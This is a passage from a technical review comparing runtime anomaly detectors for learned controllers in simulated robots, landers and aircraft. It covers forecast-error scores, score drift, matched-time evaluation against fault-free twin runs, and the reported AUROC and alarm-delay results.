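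Haider and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough samples, the smallest error would approach zero even for anomalies, but they did not see this happen with 200 samples per network. The number of features, between 5 and 23 in their tasks, probably helped prevent it, since a sample has a small error only if it matches every feature at once.

Disagreement between the networks also makes PEDM more tolerant, because any one of them can supply the matching sample. But when Haider and colleagues used only this disagreement, measured as the variance of the samples, as the anomaly score, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.49 on CartPole and from 0.89 to 0.48 on Reacher. They suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake in anomalous states.

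Their main tests used the changes in mass, force and action that RIQN detected poorly. Minor faults were changes of about 1%, and severe ones went up to 100%. The strongest baseline was a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far a state, action and next state lie from the closest examples in the normal data.

| Task | PEDM, minor faults | PEDM, severe faults | Nearest neighbours, severe faults |
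|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On HalfCheetah, the nearest-neighbour detector matched PEDM without forecasting. The forecast helped most on CartPole, where the controller compensated for even severe faults so well that it lost only 2% of its reward. The pole stayed within its usual range, so the main sign of a fault was that the system responded wrongly to commands, as with the worn elevator. Minor faults reduced the controllers' reward by at most 1%, and Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss them.

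Turning these scores into alarms proved harder. On HalfCheetah, Haider and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score in five held-out normal runs and got an F1 score of 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of faulty steps that raise an alarm. About half the steps in their test data were faulty, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every step would have scored 0.67. HalfCheetah's runs are at least five times as long as those of the other tasks, and having more normal steps tends to raise the highest score and therefore the threshold. Using the average normal score as the threshold raised F1 to 0.83, but this monitor raises a false alarm at every normal step that scores above average.

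### Longer forecasts from world models

Other researchers kept the longer horizon. Some reinforcement learning methods train the controller inside a learned simulator, called a world model, and usually discard it after training. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses this model as a monitor and derives the threshold from its predicted distribution, so nobody has to set it by hand. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) forecasts the next few steps and calculates the error once they have passed, in simulation and on real hardware. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) averages the observation error and the reward error separately over the horizon and applies a simple threshold to each.

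The 2026 paper assumes that the controller is uncertain wherever the world model's error is high, because both were trained on the same data. This assumption can fail, as in CartPole, where the controller performed well under dynamics that were absent from the world model's training data. Tracking the reward error separately may help an operator tell whether an unexpected event affects the task.

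### Noise that is correlated over time

Nasvytis and colleagues designed tests in 2024 to show what a one-step score misses. In their tests, noise is present from the start, and the controller learns to work with it. At a random moment, successive noise values become correlated, while the size of the noise stays the same. The simplest version follows the rule

Y(t) = φ·Y(t−1) + ε(t)

where Y is the noise, ε is a fresh random value at each step and φ sets how much of the last value carries over. Another version links each value to the one two steps earlier. With φ = 0.95, which Nasvytis and colleagues use as an illustration, the noise wanders slowly instead of jumping about.

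In the purest test, the readings are only noise. PEDM is trained on independent noise, where the last reading does not help predict the next, so it makes the same forecast at every step. After the switch, each reading has the same spread as before, and so does each one-step error. No score based on a single one-step error can therefore distinguish the two conditions, however good the model is.

Their own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten readings of each state dimension and calculates statistics such as the number of peaks, the correlation between successive readings and the strength of different frequencies. An isolation forest for each dimension turns these into a score, and DEXTER averages the scores. The table gives the average AUROC for both detectors in the three kinds of test.

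| Where the correlated noise enters | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is only noise | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Added to the observations | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Added to the state before each transition | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Nasvytis and colleagues also added a CUSUM rule to both detectors. They set the drift to the average normal score and chose the threshold from the highest totals in held-out normal episodes, aiming for false alarms in 1% of those episodes. In the noise-only test, DEXTER raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average, while PEDM never did.

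CUSUM did not enable PEDM to detect correlated noise because PEDM's score, like RIQN's, discards the sign of each error. Correlated noise changes the order of the errors but not their size. Averaging ten signed errors would reveal it. If each error has a standard deviation of σ, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32σ when the errors are independent and 0.92σ when they are correlated with φ = 0.95. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against unsigned one-step scores than against forecasting. They also excluded RIQN, so they provide no evidence about longer horizons.

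On the severe faults from the 2023 study, PEDM did much better than DEXTER. Its AUROC on CartPole ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, against 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER, and with CUSUM it raised the alarm within three steps on average. DEXTER took at least 50 steps and missed one fault. On Reacher, PEDM's scores ranked the steps well, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on four of the five severe faults. But its alarm worked badly, with average delays on these of between 53 and 201 steps in episodes of about 200. A few large errors in normal episodes may have pushed the threshold too high.

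For minor faults, DEXTER appeared to be ahead, with an average AUROC of 0.75 on CartPole, oddly higher than its 0.62 for severe faults. The likely explanation is that Nasvytis and colleagues reported AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever was larger, as they state in the paper's appendix. A detector with an AUROC of 0.25, which usually gave faulty steps lower scores than normal ones, would be reported as 0.75.

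Haider and colleagues' earlier results fit this explanation. Their plain isolation forest scored 0.23 for minor CartPole faults and 0.42 for severe ones, which would become 0.77 and 0.58 under the same rule. CartPole runs begin with a short settling phase that is rare in the training data, so detectors that look for rare states give these normal steps higher anomaly scores than the faulty steps that follow. A working monitor could not use such a result, because its operator would have to know beforehand that a low anomaly score means a fault.

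DEXTER's alarm times raise similar doubts. On CartPole, DEXTER took an average of 48 steps to raise an alarm after a very weak push on the pole, but never raised one after a strong push. The alarms after the weak push therefore probably had some other cause. Without DEXTER's actual false alarm rate in these tests, it is hard to know how many alarms it would have raised without a fault.

### What the conformal guarantee on transitions covers

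In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) use conformal calibration, which limits false alarms using held-out normal data, in a different role. They define a transition as out of distribution if its probability in operation differs from its probability in training. They also want to flag transitions that the controller rarely met in training or that are inherently unpredictable. Ordinary turbulence could therefore count as an anomaly even if the training flights included plenty of it.

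The detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a short random code, then reconstructs that state from the code and the current state. After training on normal transitions, it should reconstruct familiar ones accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. Each network receives the actual next state as an input, so this is not strictly forecasting.

Prashant and colleagues calibrate the detector by sorting the errors of all five networks on normal transitions. For a chosen δ, they set the threshold so that a fraction δ of these errors fall below it. The detector raises an alarm only if all five networks' errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning that the detector will catch at least that share of anomalies.

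Calibration on normal data shows only how often normal transitions reach the threshold, which is about 95% of the time with δ = 5%. It cannot establish by itself that anomalies will reach the threshold at least as often. They will if their errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, but that is an assumption about faults. A frozen sensor could violate it if its constant reading is unusually easy to reconstruct.

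Requiring all five networks to agree weakens the 95% figure further, because a low error from any one of them prevents the alarm. Each network has an average 5% chance of producing a low error on a normal transition, so the chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%. Even if the assumption about faults holds, the detector is therefore only guaranteed to catch 75% of anomalies.

By the same calculation, between 75% and 95% of normal transitions would set off an alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and use several networks to reduce false positives. A practical monitor would need δ close to 1. With δ = 99%, at most about 1% of normal transitions raise an alarm, provided the calibration data are representative, but the guaranteed detection rate is then also 1%.

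Their AUROC results don't depend on this guarantee. They ran 1,000 normal episodes for each of four tasks, plus 500 with randomly disturbed actions and 500 with altered physical parameters. The table averages the results for the two kinds of fault.

| Task | Prashant and colleagues | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
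| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

Prashant and colleagues' detector had the best average on every task, but DEXTER did better on disturbed actions in all tasks except LunarLander. In their tests, PEDM scored 0.691 on CartPole, far below the 0.96 reported in the original PEDM paper. This may be partly because they drew the altered parameters at random from ranges that include the training values, so some of the "faulty" episodes were nearly normal.

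They also trained the networks on pairs of states two steps apart. This made detection more accurate but slower, as one would expect from a longer horizon, though they give no figures.

### Two statistics in place of a forecast

Aljaafari and colleagues simplified DEXTER in 2025. According to them, DEXTER calculates 794 statistics for each state dimension. Their detector, DEEDEE, keeps the ten-step window and the isolation forests but uses only two. One is the mean of the readings in the window. The other is a kernel similarity, which is proportional to

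exp(−d/h²)

where d is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the nine before it, and h sets how quickly the similarity falls as they differ. DEEDEE has no model of the dynamics and does not use the controller's actions.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested it on the correlated noise from 2024 and the faults from 2023. The table averages their AUROC figures.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
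|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Pusher, minor faults | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pusher, severe faults | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Reacher, minor faults | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reacher, severe faults | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The DEEDEE paper summarises its results as an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points, where accuracy means AUROC. DEEDEE beat DEXTER by 5 points on noisy observations and 9 on noisy states, but fell about 3 points behind on the other faults. Over all 44 comparisons, its lead was less than 3 points.

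They also report that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation, based on training times of 2.17 seconds for DEEDEE, 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. DEEDEE therefore trains about 110 times faster than PEDM, the forecasting detector. However, training happens once, before the monitor goes into use, and four minutes is rarely an obstacle. On a small onboard computer, the time each detector needs per step matters more, and the training times don't measure that.

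### Easy faults or an unnecessary forecast

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither of its statistics measures correlation. One possible explanation is that correlation moves both statistics well outside their normal range. At φ = 0.95, the mean of ten errors has nearly three times the standard deviation it has when the noise is uncorrelated. The latest reading is also more like the nine before it, so the expected value of d falls from 18σ² to about 4σ². The mean alone reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on noisy observations, compared with 0.62 for PEDM.

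These tests are hard for a one-step score but easy for almost any method that combines several readings. They are a good reason to include a window mean as a baseline whenever a forecasting monitor is tested. They do not show that a forecast adds nothing, since averaging the signed forecast errors would use the same information.

The Pusher results are weaker evidence than they appear. DEEDEE scored about the same for 1% changes as for severe ones, which suggests it was responding to something other than the fault. Haider and colleagues found that Pusher, like CartPole, has a settling phase that gives density-based detectors an AUROC far below 0.5 on minor faults. Aljaafari and colleagues closely followed the evaluation procedure of Nasvytis and colleagues, and none of the values they reported is below 0.5. If Aljaafari and colleagues also reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, the settling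 phase could explain much of DEEDEE's apparent success on Pusher.

The severe faults on Reacher test the need for a forecast more clearly. When the fault altered the controller's actions, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. As with the worn elevator, even ten readings in a row can look ordinary until a detector compares them with the command. A forecast is one way to make that comparison, though the nearest-neighbour detector on HalfCheetah shows that it isn't always the only way. PEDM did not do better on every change in dynamics. When Reacher's mass changed, it scored 0.56 and DEEDEE scored 0.72. In later independent tests, Mittag and colleagues ranked PEDM only slightly ahead of DEXTER and of simple window statistics.

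Aljaafari and colleagues ask whether their detector, DEEDEE, mainly detects the arrival of noise, whatever its type. They call for harder benchmarks, including faults designed to evade detection. An obvious candidate is a fault that preserves the mean and variability of every reading and changes only how the readings depend on the actions.

### Whether DEEDEE can run as an alarm

DEEDEE's abstract describes one of the two statistics as an "episode-wise mean". A mean over a whole episode could not serve as a runtime alarm, because it is not available until the episode ends. A running mean from the start of the episode would respond too slowly. If a fault after 500 normal steps shifts a reading by one unit, ten faulty steps move the running mean by only about 0.02 units.

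The algorithm in the paper instead uses the mean of the last ten readings, so it can run during an episode. At ten readings a second, a sudden shift has its full effect on the mean after one second, though a large shift could trigger an alarm sooner. Aljaafari and colleagues do not report detection delays, so it is unknown how quickly DEEDEE raises an alarm at an acceptable false alarm rate.

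## The 2026 comparisons that control for score drift

Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues all started a fault partway through a test run and kept it going until the end. They labelled the steps before the fault began as normal and the rest as anomalous. Because the anomalous steps always come last, a score that rises during a run for any reason will appear to detect the fault.

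### How drift imitates detection

Forecast errors change during normal runs. A simulated lander's next state is easy to forecast while it descends smoothly. When its legs touch the ground, its speed changes abruptly and the forecast error jumps, although nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues call such changes score drift. They report that the errors of learned models typically rise late in a run, particularly around contacts and near the end.

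A "detector" that ignores the system and outputs the number of the current step shows how much score drift can inflate AUROC. Within any one run, this clock scores every faulty step higher than every normal one, so its AUROC is 1.0. Danesh and Fern calculated AUROC for each run and averaged the results, so the clock would have topped their benchmark. Haider and colleagues pooled the steps of 100 runs in which the fault started at a random time. Pooling lowers the clock's score, because a late step in one run may be normal while an earlier step in another is faulty. But if the faults' starting times are spread evenly over runs of equal length, the clock still scores 0.83.

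Drift can also hide a fault, as the settling phase at the start of CartPole and Pusher runs did for some detectors.

Other fields have a similar problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that many anomalies in datasets from Yahoo and NASA occur near the end of the recording, because real systems often run until they fail. An algorithm that just flags the last point will often be right.

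### Comparing a faulty run with its twin

Matched-time evaluation prevents a detector from scoring well just because faulty steps come later in a run. Researchers run the simulator twice with the same controller and random seed, once with the fault and once without. If the fault starts at step 167 of 500, they calculate AUROC by comparing the scores from step 167 onwards in the two runs. A clock baseline, which uses the time step as its score, produces identical scores in both runs, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

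Here is an invented run of six steps in which a fault starts at step 4 and raises the score by 0.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free twin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Faulty run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Comparing late steps with early ones in the faulty run gives an AUROC of 1.0, which greatly overstates a small effect. Comparing steps 4 to 6 of the two runs gives six correct pairs out of nine, or 0.67. Every faulty score is higher than the normal twin's score at the same step, but the AUROC also compares scores from different steps, such as faulty step 4 and normal step 6. Using the same steps from both runs keeps drift from inflating the result, but drift can still obscure a real difference. A monitor that first subtracted the usual score for each step would get 1.0 here, and that result would reflect a real difference between the runs.

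The null test measures the artefact directly. Researchers take a fault-free run, label its later steps as if a fault had started, and calculate AUROC within that run. Since there is no fault to detect, any value far from 0.5, such as the 1.0 that the twin in the table would score, comes from drift.

Mittag and colleagues ran this test on LunarLander in July 2026. Five of their eight detectors, including PEDM, the one-step forecasting ensemble, scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and a sixth scored 0.81. The other two were an autoencoder, which reconstructs each state from a compressed version, at 0.46, and a detector based on how common each state is, at 0.38. Drift would therefore have made those two look worse.

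Mittag and colleagues also report an adjusted figure, the ordinary AUROC minus the null result plus 0.5, but only as a diagnostic. The adjustment can understate fault detection. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a detector that already gets 0.65 from drift can gain at most 0.35 from the fault. Subtracting the averages would put PEDM below 0.80, while the comparison with twins gives 0.874.

When a fault affects the running system, the faulty run and its twin diverge once the fault begins, even though they share a seed. A lander with a stuck engine, for example, may be tumbling while its twin sits on the pad. The comparison then credits a detector for detecting the consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself. The method also needs a simulator that can repeat a run exactly, so it can't be used on real flights.

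### Eight detectors on one lander

OOD-RL-Bench, the July benchmark, uses one trained controller that lands a craft by firing one of three engines or none. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. PEDM had the highest average matched-time AUROC, 0.874, followed by simple statistics of recent readings at 0.839. No other detector scored above 0.73.

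The largest correction was to a divergence-based detector, which finds the stretch of normal data most similar to the latest readings and measures how quickly the current run moves away from it. When late steps were compared with early ones, this detector averaged 0.90, nearly as high as PEDM's 0.94. When the comparison was with fault-free twins instead, its average fell to 0.54, close to chance, while PEDM's fell by only 0.06.

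The table gives the best detector for each fault. Mittag and colleagues produced the first five faults by altering the recorded readings after a normal run, and the last four by changing the simulation during flight.

| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 |
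| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Recording | State density | 0.997 |
| Readings delayed | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine command | Live run | State density | 0.919 |
| All movements enlarged | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Movements enlarged when the main engine fires | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 |

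Forecasting was most useful for changed dynamics and delayed readings. The stuck engine is an exception among the live faults. It soon sends the lander to places it rarely visits, which a density detector can detect without a model of motion. Mittag and colleagues warn that this result reflects the aftermath of the fault and does not show that the detector can diagnose an actuator fault.

The low score in the last row may come partly from the labels. The fault acts only when the main engine fires, but the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as anomalous. If the engine fires on 27% of those steps, a one-step detector that ranked them above every normal step, and ranked the other anomalous steps no better than chance, would have an AUROC of 0.635. PEDM's score is almost exactly that, so it may have detected the affected steps much better than its overall score suggests.

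PEDM ranked first but worked poorly as an alarm in this benchmark. With its threshold set at the highest held-out normal score, it took an average of 272 steps to fire, where a value of 334 means it never fired. Window statistics, which had a more lenient threshold, took an average of 49 steps.

The July ranking covers only one controller and one task, so it could reflect peculiarities of how this lander flies. Mittag and colleagues present it mainly as a demonstration of the benchmark.

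### Setting the severity before testing detectors

A detector's score depends heavily on the strength of the fault. PEDM scored 0.927 when every movement of the lander was 2.2 times its normal size, 0.826 at 1.6 times, and 0.608 at 1.15 times. A researcher can therefore produce a lead for a new detector, without inventing any data, by trying several strengths and reporting only the one that best separates it from its rivals.

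In their November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues chose the fault severities before running any detector. For each fault in each task, they ran one pilot controller with the fault at a range of strengths and measured how much it changed the run. The measure could be the typical difference between the altered readings and the twin's for a sensor fault, or the gap between commanded and executed actions for an actuator fault. They fitted a curve that could only rise or stay level, then picked five severities that produced about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect.

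Nasvytis and colleagues had used an earlier form of this idea, choosing noise levels that reduced a controller's reward by about 1, 25 or 50%. Measuring the run itself also captures faults that the controller compensates for. However, the resulting levels only rank severity within each type of fault. The middle level of noise and the middle level of a stuck actuator need not be equally serious, and a level chosen with the pilot controller may affect another controller differently.

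The study covers six tasks. Three involve walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). The others are LunarLander, the swinging arm Acrobot, and Breakout, a miniature video game whose pixels Mittag and colleagues convert into 128 numbers with a fixed random formula. They trained ten controllers for each task and repeated the whole procedure, including fitting the detectors, for each controller. They calculated margins of error from differences between controllers, because runs of the same controller reflect the same learned behavior and so are not independent.

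### Forward and reverse models

The new detector in the November study, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), uses two neural networks trained on normal runs. The forward network takes the current state and action and predicts the change to the next state. The reverse network takes the next state and the same action and predicts the change back to the current state. If a command raises the aircraft's pitch from 4.0 to 4.2 degrees, the forward network should predict a change of +0.2 degrees and the reverse network a change of −0.2 degrees.

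ACTI treats the errors of each network as draws from a bell curve whose spread it estimates from normal data. This turns each error into a log-likelihood, a number that is lower the more unusual the error is. The difference between the two gives a contrast:

contrast(t) = log-likelihood of the forward step − log-likelihood of the reverse step

The contrast was meant to cancel the effect of moments that are hard to predict in both directions. For example, if a normal touchdown lowers both log-likelihoods by 5, the contrast stays the same, whereas a forward-only detector would register a large error. The risk is that the contrast also cancels the effect of a fault that is equally hard to predict in both directions.

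ACTI then compares the contrast with its average and standard deviation at the same time step in 20 other normal runs:

score(t) = |contrast(t) − average(t)| / standard deviation(t)

This per-step calibration removes much of the drift that a clock would exploit. The absolute value matters because faults can move the contrast in either direction. On Breakout at the middle severity, the AUROC was 0.491 for the signed contrast and 0.922 for its distance from normal. Finally, ACTI averages the last 20 scores to smooth out isolated peaks.

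ACTI-Forward has the same calibration and smoothing as ACTI but no reverse network. It uses only the forward log-likelihood, so it is an ordinary one-step forecast check. Mittag and colleagues included it to test whether the contrast was responsible for ACTI's performance.

### What the November comparison found

The main ranking averages over six tasks, four faults and five severities. The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The third column is the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays are measured at a different threshold, which about 5% of normal steps exceed.

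| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Single forward network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

ACTI's AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's (95% interval 0.037 to 0.044). The gap was largest for weak faults. At the lowest severity, ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827, but at the upper levels they differed by 0.01 to 0.02. The difference in their delays was not statistically significant.

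These short delays were measured with a lenient limit on false alarms, 5% of steps. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would have an average delay of 19 steps. ACTI averages over 20 steps, so its false alarms probably come in clusters, and a chance alarm would take longer to arrive. This makes its delay of 11 steps better evidence than the comparison with 19 suggests. Still, the delays would be longer at a false alarm rate that an operator could tolerate. PEDM's delay fell from 272 steps in July to 12.5 in November, which shows how much a delay can depend on the threshold, although the faults and tasks also changed.

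The detectors differed more clearly in speed. ACTI took a median of 1.7 microseconds per transition, and PEDM took 222. DEXTER, which calculates hundreds of statistics for each state dimension, took between 4 and 117 milliseconds depending on the task. At ten checks a second, PEDM's computation time is negligible, but DEXTER would be too slow on Breakout.

The null test gave positive results for eight of the fifteen detectors across the six tasks, including PEDM and ACTI, even though ACTI is calibrated per step. Mittag and colleagues report which results were statistically significant but not how large they were, so some may be small. To check that matching with twins had not removed the real signal, they also randomly swapped the labels of the faulty run and its twin in blocks of 25 steps, 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors did better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones.

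### Where the improvement came from

Adding the reverse network did not measurably improve detection. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than ACTI-Forward's, a difference well within chance. ACTI-Forward was also 2.2 steps faster and had a slightly but significantly better area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how many of the flagged steps are truly faulty as the threshold varies. Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward over ACTI, the detector they set out to test. They suggest that per-step calibration may already have removed part of the shared difficulty that the contrast was meant to cancel. The two networks may also make similar errors because they learn from the same transitions.

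Smoothing had the largest measured effect. At the middle severity, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of one raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Calibrating each step separately, instead of using one average and standard deviation for the whole run, raised AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps. Drift cannot inflate a matched-time AUROC, so this small gain comes from reducing the spread within each set of scores, as in the six-step example.

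The 0.040 gain from smoothing is almost as large as ACTI's whole lead over PEDM, though it was measured at only one severity. Mittag and colleagues describe smoothing and per-step calibration for ACTI and its variants but not for PEDM. The single forward network, which also lacks both, is the same size as ACTI's forward network and scored 0.911. With calibration, smoothing and a better way to account for how errors in different features vary together, it would be close to ACTI-Forward, which scored about 0.960. PEDM, which uses five networks and many samples from them, scored only 0.006 higher than the single network. An engineer who already runs PEDM should therefore try averaging its scores before replacing it.

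This agrees with the theoretical result that adding up one-step errors reveals weak, lasting faults. But ACTI discards the signs of the errors before averaging them, and none of the fifteen detectors averages signed forecast errors.

### The value of knowing the action

Including the action raised AUROC by 0.010 on average, with gains ranging from 0.001 on LunarLander and Breakout to 0.024 on Ant. In an earlier pilot with one controller and no twins, the gain had appeared to be 0.09.

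In one test outside the main ranking, including the action mattered much more than it did on average. When LunarLander's readings arrived late, ACTI scored about 0.68 with the action and 0.52 without it. Delayed states still follow the normal dynamics, so a model that receives only states has almost nothing to detect once the delay has begun. The delay becomes visible only when the model compares the states with the actions.

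Knowing the action did not help ACTI detect the fault designed to favor detectors that receive it. On Breakout, this fault shrank the changes that follow particular actions. Shrinking or enlarging these changes is hard to detect for any method that scores each step separately. ACTI scored 0.894 with the action and 0.897 without it, while PEDM scored 0.600. PEDM also receives the action, so the action does not explain the gap. Smoothing is a likely reason, because a 20-step average raises the scores of unaffected steps near an affected one, and those steps also count as anomalous.

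### Faults that never reach the controller

Only four of the nine faults qualified in all six tasks and entered the main ranking: independent noise, readings dropping to zero, shifted and more variable readings, and a stuck actuator. The first three were applied to recordings after each run, so the controller had correct readings throughout and only the detector received the altered ones.

A real sensor fault is harder to detect than one added to a recording, because the controller reacts to it. With the drifting altimeter, the controller keeps the reading near 300 metres. If researchers add the same drift to a recording of a normal flight, the controller can't correct it, so the reading climbs away from 300 and even a simple range check will eventually detect the fault. The 2021 benchmark was more realistic in this respect, since Danesh and Fern corrupted the readings before the controller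 received them.

The three recording faults also favour monitors that check one step at a time. Fresh noise and readings that jump to zero at random both break the link between one state and the next. They resemble the independent disturbances that Nasvytis and colleagues criticised as too easy. ACTI's average of 0.958 therefore mostly measures how well it detects damaged data, and only a quarter of it comes from a fault that changes how the system moves.

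### Changed dynamics outside the main ranking

Mittag and colleagues screened 54 combinations of fault and task and excluded 15. They excluded constant and gradual scaling of movements from HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because strong changes to the dynamics made those simulations numerically unstable. Scaling triggered by particular actions also failed in all three tasks. It produced too few distinct levels of effect in HalfCheetah and Humanoid, and in Ant the triggering action was too rare or too common. As a result, none of the walking or running robots was tested with scaled dynamics. After seeing how many faults had failed, but before testing any detector, they also lowered the number of faults required in every task from six to four.

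The other three tasks contain the remaining eight tests of changed dynamics. The table compares PEDM with ACTI without actions and with window statistics, averaged over the five severities.

| Task and fault | PEDM | ACTI without actions | Window statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, constant scaling | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| LunarLander, gradual scaling | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.657 |
| Acrobot, constant scaling | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.621 |
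| Acrobot, gradual scaling | 0.894 | 0.879 | 0.584 |
| Acrobot, scaling after certain actions | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.490 |
| Breakout, constant scaling | 0.727 | 0.890 | 0.917 |
| Breakout, gradual scaling | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
| Breakout, scaling after certain actions | 0.600 | 0.897 | 0.586 |

On LunarLander and Acrobot, ACTI no longer leads PEDM. Without actions, ACTI averages 0.792 over the five tests, compared with 0.797 for PEDM. Including the action changes little, with scores of 0.805 and 0.724 for the two LunarLander faults. Both forecasting detectors score well above window statistics, which average 0.615, so these tests are better evidence for forecasting than the main ranking is.

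Breakout gives the opposite result for constant and gradual scaling, where window statistics rank first. In Breakout, the fault acts on the observations that feed back to the controller, because the game has no mass or friction to change. The results are therefore weak evidence about a robot with a heavier load or a worn joint.

The November scores on LunarLander are also lower than those from July, when PEDM reached 0.927 for constant scaling and 0.869 for gradual scaling. This is partly because the July figures come from a single strong setting, while the November figures include weak faults. Gradual scaling on LunarLander remains hard for every detector tested when scores are averaged over all severities.

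### The horizon remains untested

Every forecasting detector in the two studies predicts one step ahead. Neither study includes RIQN, which forecasts 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. The divergence-based detector follows a run for several steps, but it measures how fast the run separates from a similar normal one, and Mittag and colleagues did not vary how far ahead it looks. ACTI's 20-step window averages 20 separate forecasts, each starting from the latest reading at the time, so it is not a 20-step horizon.

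The missing comparison matters most for gradual faults, where a longer forecast should help most. Smoothing might help as much with less computation, or combining them might work better than either alone. A direct test would compare a multi-step forecaster with ACTI-Forward using the same normal data, calibration and limit on false alarms.

Score drift also makes the 2021 horizon results harder to interpret. Danesh and Fern compared late steps with early ones, and forecasts that use their own output as input may drift more over a run than one-step forecasts do. Drift could therefore inflate the AUROC at 10 or 20 steps more than the AUROC at one step, or less if errors shrink once a robot settles into a regular gait. Neither 2026 study repeats the horizon experiment with fault-free twins.

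## Experiments on simulated aircraft and evidence from real flights

Most aircraft experiments with runtime monitors use a conventional autopilot or a scripted pilot instead of a learned controller. They show how accurately a model can forecast an aircraft's motion and how much warning the forecast gives, but they are weaker evidence about how a learned controller behaves once conditions change. Two experiments did use learned controllers. One had a simulated aircraft taxi using a camera, and in the other a trained network flew a 600-gram quadcopter in simulation and in reality.

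### Recurrent networks on simulated airliner approaches

Researchers were using recurrent networks to forecast aircraft measurements five years before RIQN. For *Anomaly Detection in Aircraft Data Using Recurrent Neural Networks (RNN)* (2016), Nanduri and Sherry simulated 500 Boeing 777 approaches to San Francisco in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, because airlines keep their flight recordings confidential. Software issued the pilot's commands, and no learned controller was involved.

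Each network received 21 measurements and autopilot settings every two seconds and forecast the next set, so the forecast horizon was one step. Nanduri and Sherry tried 20 versions, most of which used the previous 60 steps. They scored each flight by its average squared forecast error.

Eleven test flights each contained a different anomaly, such as a very fast approach, an automatic landing without full flaps or a late change of runway. Most of these anomalies deviate from normal procedure. The aircraft still responds as usual, so detecting them depends more on knowing how crews fly an approach than how the aircraft moves.

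The networks found nine of the 11 anomalies, though one of those detections was ambiguous. The best version of an older method, which compares compressed recordings of whole flights, found six. The networks also raised no false alarms on 11 normal flights, but that is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of normal flights would have a 9% chance of raising none. The paper's counts imply that four of the 478 training flights were also anomalous.

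One of the two missed anomalies was a brief, unusually high pitch rate. This miss counts against Nanduri and Sherry's argument that recurrent networks can detect anomalies in quantities missing from the data, because pitch rate is their example. The two-second interval may have been too coarse to capture a short spike, and averaging the error over a whole flight would dilute it further. The average is also available only after the flight. Nanduri and Sherry suggest using the networks on the flight deck but did not measure how soon an alarm would have come.

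### Warning that an F-16 will fly too low

Lindemann and colleagues test a forecast warning on a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The monitor estimates whether the aircraft's altitude will fall below 750 metres at any of the next 200 steps, a horizon of two seconds. Altitude is the only quantity with a limit. The controller is conventional, with programmed rules that choose the stages of the manoeuvre and standard feedback loops that fly them.

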